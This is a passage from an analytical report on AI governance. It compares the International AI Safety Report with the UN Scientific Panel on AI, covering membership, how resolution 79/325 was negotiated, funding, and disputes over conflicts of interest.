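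The two memberships differ more by country. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, 17 of which had no nominee of their own on the Safety Report's 2026 advisory panel, although five of those 17 belong to the EU, which had one. Eight of the Panel's members are African, while only three African countries nominated advisers to the Safety Report.

The United States is one of the 17. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nominating nations for 2026, and the 29 countries named in the Safety Report do not include the US, so the American government evidently had no nominee. Pouget and colleagues had called participation by the countries most involved in building advanced AI an "absolute minimum" for the annual report. The Safety Report no longer meets that standard at the level of governments, although many American researchers still contribute. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel in a personal capacity,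 although their government objected to the appointments.

### Links between the bodies and the next editions

The UN Panel's report mentions no memorandum of understanding with the Safety Report and no exchange of observers. The clearest formal link is the UN's right to nominate someone to the Expert Advisory Panel, and that right predates the UN Panel. Other coordination seems to depend on the people who serve on both bodies and on the Safety Report's stated aim of complementing the UN Panel.

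None of the three candidates from 2024 has become the Safety Report's permanent host. Its organisers now publish shorter reports, called Key Updates, between full editions because they found the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. In November 2025 the office of the report's chair announced one, on risk management and technical safeguards, in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The UN Panel plans similar thematic briefs, on subjects that may include the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. Briefs on the environment and child safety would add little to the overlap, but the subject of governance instruments is close to the Safety Report's chapter on risk management.

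The UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions "future reports" but gives no date for a third full edition. The UN Panel's next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If the Safety Report keeps to its usual timing, its next edition would come out a few months before that.

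## What lessons went into the panel's mandate?

Much of resolution 79/325 follows the Advisory Body's 2024 advice, and the resolution does not mention the Safety Report. Several clauses would remedy weaknesses that reviewers had found in the Safety Report, such as its focus on risks and the small number of countries involved. But the Advisory Body had asked for most of the same things, so these clauses are weak evidence that the Safety Report influenced the resolution. The negotiators' best-documented concern was how to protect the scientists from governments, AI companies and the UN itself.

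### The clauses and their likely sources

The UN General Assembly followed the Advisory Body's recommendations on the Panel's size and yearly report. It also kept a mix of nominations, through an open call in which governments' candidates receive "due consideration". It did not adopt quarterly digests, but the Panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary.

The UN had the idea for these briefs before the Safety Report published its similar Key Updates. Spain and Costa Rica, which led the negotiations, proposed "specialized briefs" in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline dated 28 February. The first Key Update came out that autumn. The Panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

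The Panel must assess opportunities as well as risks. In August 2024, reviewers criticised the interim Safety Report for its focus on risk, and a month later the Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact called for wider coverage. Negotiators may have known of the criticism, but developing countries had their own reasons to want to hear about benefits. At the Assembly's first meeting with the co-chairs, in June 2026, India's delegate said that risks "should not become the sole focus" of the Panel's work, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

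Military uses of AI are outside the Panel's mandate. Guterres seemed to expect the Panel to address them when he presented the candidates in February 2026. Asked about AI in Gaza, he said he hoped the Panel would help clarify what was happening with the weaponization of AI (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel had left out military applications, as its mandate required, but had covered cyberattacks, which criminals and terrorists can also carry out.

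The British government chose the Safety Report's single chair, while the Panel's members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. These are the clauses that respond most directly to the Advisory Body's complaint about exclusion, although that complaint was about AI initiatives outside the UN in general, not the Safety Report in particular.

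Neither the Safety Report nor the Panel may recommend policies. The UN could equally have taken this restriction from the IPCC or from the Safety Report. Some governments would prefer a looser one. In June, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked whether the Panel's report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio answered that the Panel made no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it.

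### From the outline to the final text

In their February 2025 outline, Spain and Costa Rica repeated the Global Digital Compact's phrase about drawing on existing initiatives. This was the closest the negotiators came to the Advisory Body's advice to partner with projects like the Safety Report. The phrase does not appear in the first full draft (the "zero draft" of 19 March), in the second, third or fourth revision, or in the resolution. Neither the outline nor any of these later texts names the Safety Report.

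Under the final text, the Panel analyses existing research and may consult outside experts informally. It can therefore use the Safety Report, but it has no duty to work with the report's organisers. In June 2026, Britain's delegate asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa replied that the report had been "an important source" and that the Panel had relied on its synthesis, but she mentioned no arrangement between the two projects.

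The zero draft divided the Panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to it, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. (CADE is a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy.)

The first revision, on 15 May, merged the committees into one body of 40 but gave governments a new forum. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes this forum, a "Plenary on AI", which would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and offer input. The Plenary would also elect half of a 20-person committee to appoint the Panel's members. The second revision, on 4 June, dropped the Plenary and the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would propose a list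 of members for the Assembly to appoint, and the co-chairs would meet the Assembly once a year, later changed to up to twice a year.

Negotiators also weakened or removed some provisions of the zero draft and then brought them back:

| | Zero draft, 19 March | Revision 2, 4 June | Revision 3, 24 June | Revision 4, 17 July | Resolution, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Required at nomination | Encouraged at nomination and during the term | Required at nomination and during the term | As revision 3 | As revision 3 |
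| Working groups and outside experts | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most members allowed | No limit | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Governments' nominations | Invited | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
| Secretariat | Three UN bodies named | Existing resources | Existing resources | Existing resources | Existing resources |

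Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes some of the disagreements in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, while the countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. But there was wide agreement on protecting the experts from big technology companies. Governments also wanted to limit the UN's role to administration, because its agencies compete for mandates and money. They could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague text.

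Governments chose a yearly report written by scientists alone, against the advice of both Pouget and colleagues and Morse and colleagues. If Oweke is right, the North's resistance and the failure to agree on anything more elaborate mattered at least as much to this choice as any endorsement of the Safety Report's method. Oweke represented one side in these talks, and the other side might describe them differently. He compares the Panel with the IPCC and IPBES and does not mention the Safety Report. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the Advisory Body, also cites the IPCC as the best-known precedent.

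Because the resolution is vague, the Panel had to write most of its own rules. Its members set up seven working groups, each with a volunteer to keep it on schedule. At their meeting in Madrid in April 2026, they also decided that nobody could veto the report, but anyone who refused to endorse it could have the disagreement stated at the end. Nobody recorded a disagreement. The Safety Report's advisers have a similar right to record dissent. Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report, may have brought the idea to the Panel, although neither co-chair told the Assembly where it came from.

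### What outside groups asked for

In a proposal dated 28 April 2025, Morse and colleagues wanted governments to have influence without control. A council of member states would approve a central group of 15 to 20 experts nominated by the Secretary-General. It would also approve the yearly report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Morse and colleagues argued that governments' support would bring a report more publicity and more effect on policy. To protect the report's science, the central experts could have no current ties to industry or government, though each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council.

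They also drew on the Safety Report to argue that each working group needed an institution behind it, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute. Individual experts might leave after a short time because of the workload, while an institution could learn from one report to the next. Governments did not adopt this idea, the state council or the bar on industry ties, although the Secretary-General proposes the members and a body of governments appoints them.

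ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a joint letter from seven organisations and three individuals, warned of both "corporate capture" and "state dominance". The signatories feared that an Advisory Committee elected by governments could neutralise what the experts wrote. They asked for members to disclose their interests throughout their terms as well as at nomination. They also wanted the Panel's mandate to rest on human rights law, and the Dialogue to meet somewhere safer for civil society than New York, such as Geneva.

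The signatories got a single panel, ongoing disclosure and a first full Dialogue in Geneva. But the resolution mentions human rights only as a topic for the Dialogue, which will also meet in New York in 2027. The match on disclosure is close enough to suggest that the letter helped, but it doesn't prove it, because governments also wanted to protect the experts from technology companies.

CCIA (2025), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, considered it essential that the Panel include industry representatives. The ICC (2025), another business group, wanted private-sector scientists to count towards the Panel's mix of disciplines. The final text reserves no seats for industry but does not exclude company employees.

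### Choosing the members

In their outline, Spain and Costa Rica had proposed that a selection committee oversee an open nomination process. The resolution requires an open call with published criteria, but leaves the choice of 40 names to the Secretary-General, António Guterres. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications for him.

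The Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States, which leads in AI, and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the UN had overstepped its authority and expertise, and objected to how the members were chosen. That objection has some basis, since negotiators had considered an independent committee and dropped it. The charge of overreach is harder to support, because the text forbids the Panel to prescribe policy.

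Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. It saw a potential conflict of interest in his appointment, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* also notes. Members serve in their personal capacity, but only UN employment disqualifies a candidate, so people who work for governments can join.

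The limit of two members per affiliation prevents one company from filling many seats, but it does not limit the industry's total. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of these members, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of a Microsoft lab. Morse and colleagues' rule would have kept them off the central committee, but it would also have deprived the Panel of people who know from the inside how companies build these systems.

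### Money and staff

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". When Guterres presented the candidates, a South African journalist told him that no such resources existed, since the UN itself was talking about running out of money in July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of global interest, and that member states were obliged to pay their dues.

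The zero draft had said the secretariat's staff would come from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the secretariat to the technology office, so they referred instead to a wider working group of UN agencies. Guterres still drew the staff from the same three bodies, under his technology envoy. The text was loose enough to allow this, but the result is close to the arrangement governments had tried to avoid.

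The Panel's preliminary report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund created with technology wealth, as donors that have paid for some of the work. Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid. In June, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings, which he considered vital.

The Safety Report has had a steadier source of support than the Panel. Kahl (2026) notes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, without competition, and listed Bengio's role as chair as the first reason. Governments gave the Panel no dedicated budget, even though Pouget and colleagues had doubted that the UN could match the expertise of the report's secretariat.

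### Conflicts of interest

At the June meeting, the EU's delegate asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa said that members disclosed their interests continually and that the Panel strictly limited who could attend its meetings or see its documents. These practices go further than the resolution, which requires disclosure but does not require the declarations to be published, or specify who should review them or when a member should step aside.

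Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised these gaps a week after the preliminary report came out. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body, which proposed the Panel. They found donors' names but no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the Panel to do both, publishing its members' declarations and having a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also proposed pooled funding, so that no government's money would be tied to a particular output.

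The dispute grew sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Four days earlier, the Panel had published its first brief, on a security breach by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Ties to donors do not show that anyone changed a finding, but without published declarations, outsiders cannot judge how serious they are or test Ressa's assurance that the safeguards work.

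Kahl raises a similar question about Bengio, who has chaired the Safety Report, joined the advisory board of a British research funding programme, and led a project it funds. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks who checks the combination. As a Panel member, Bengio must disclose such professional interests, but the resolution does not make anyone responsible for assessing them.
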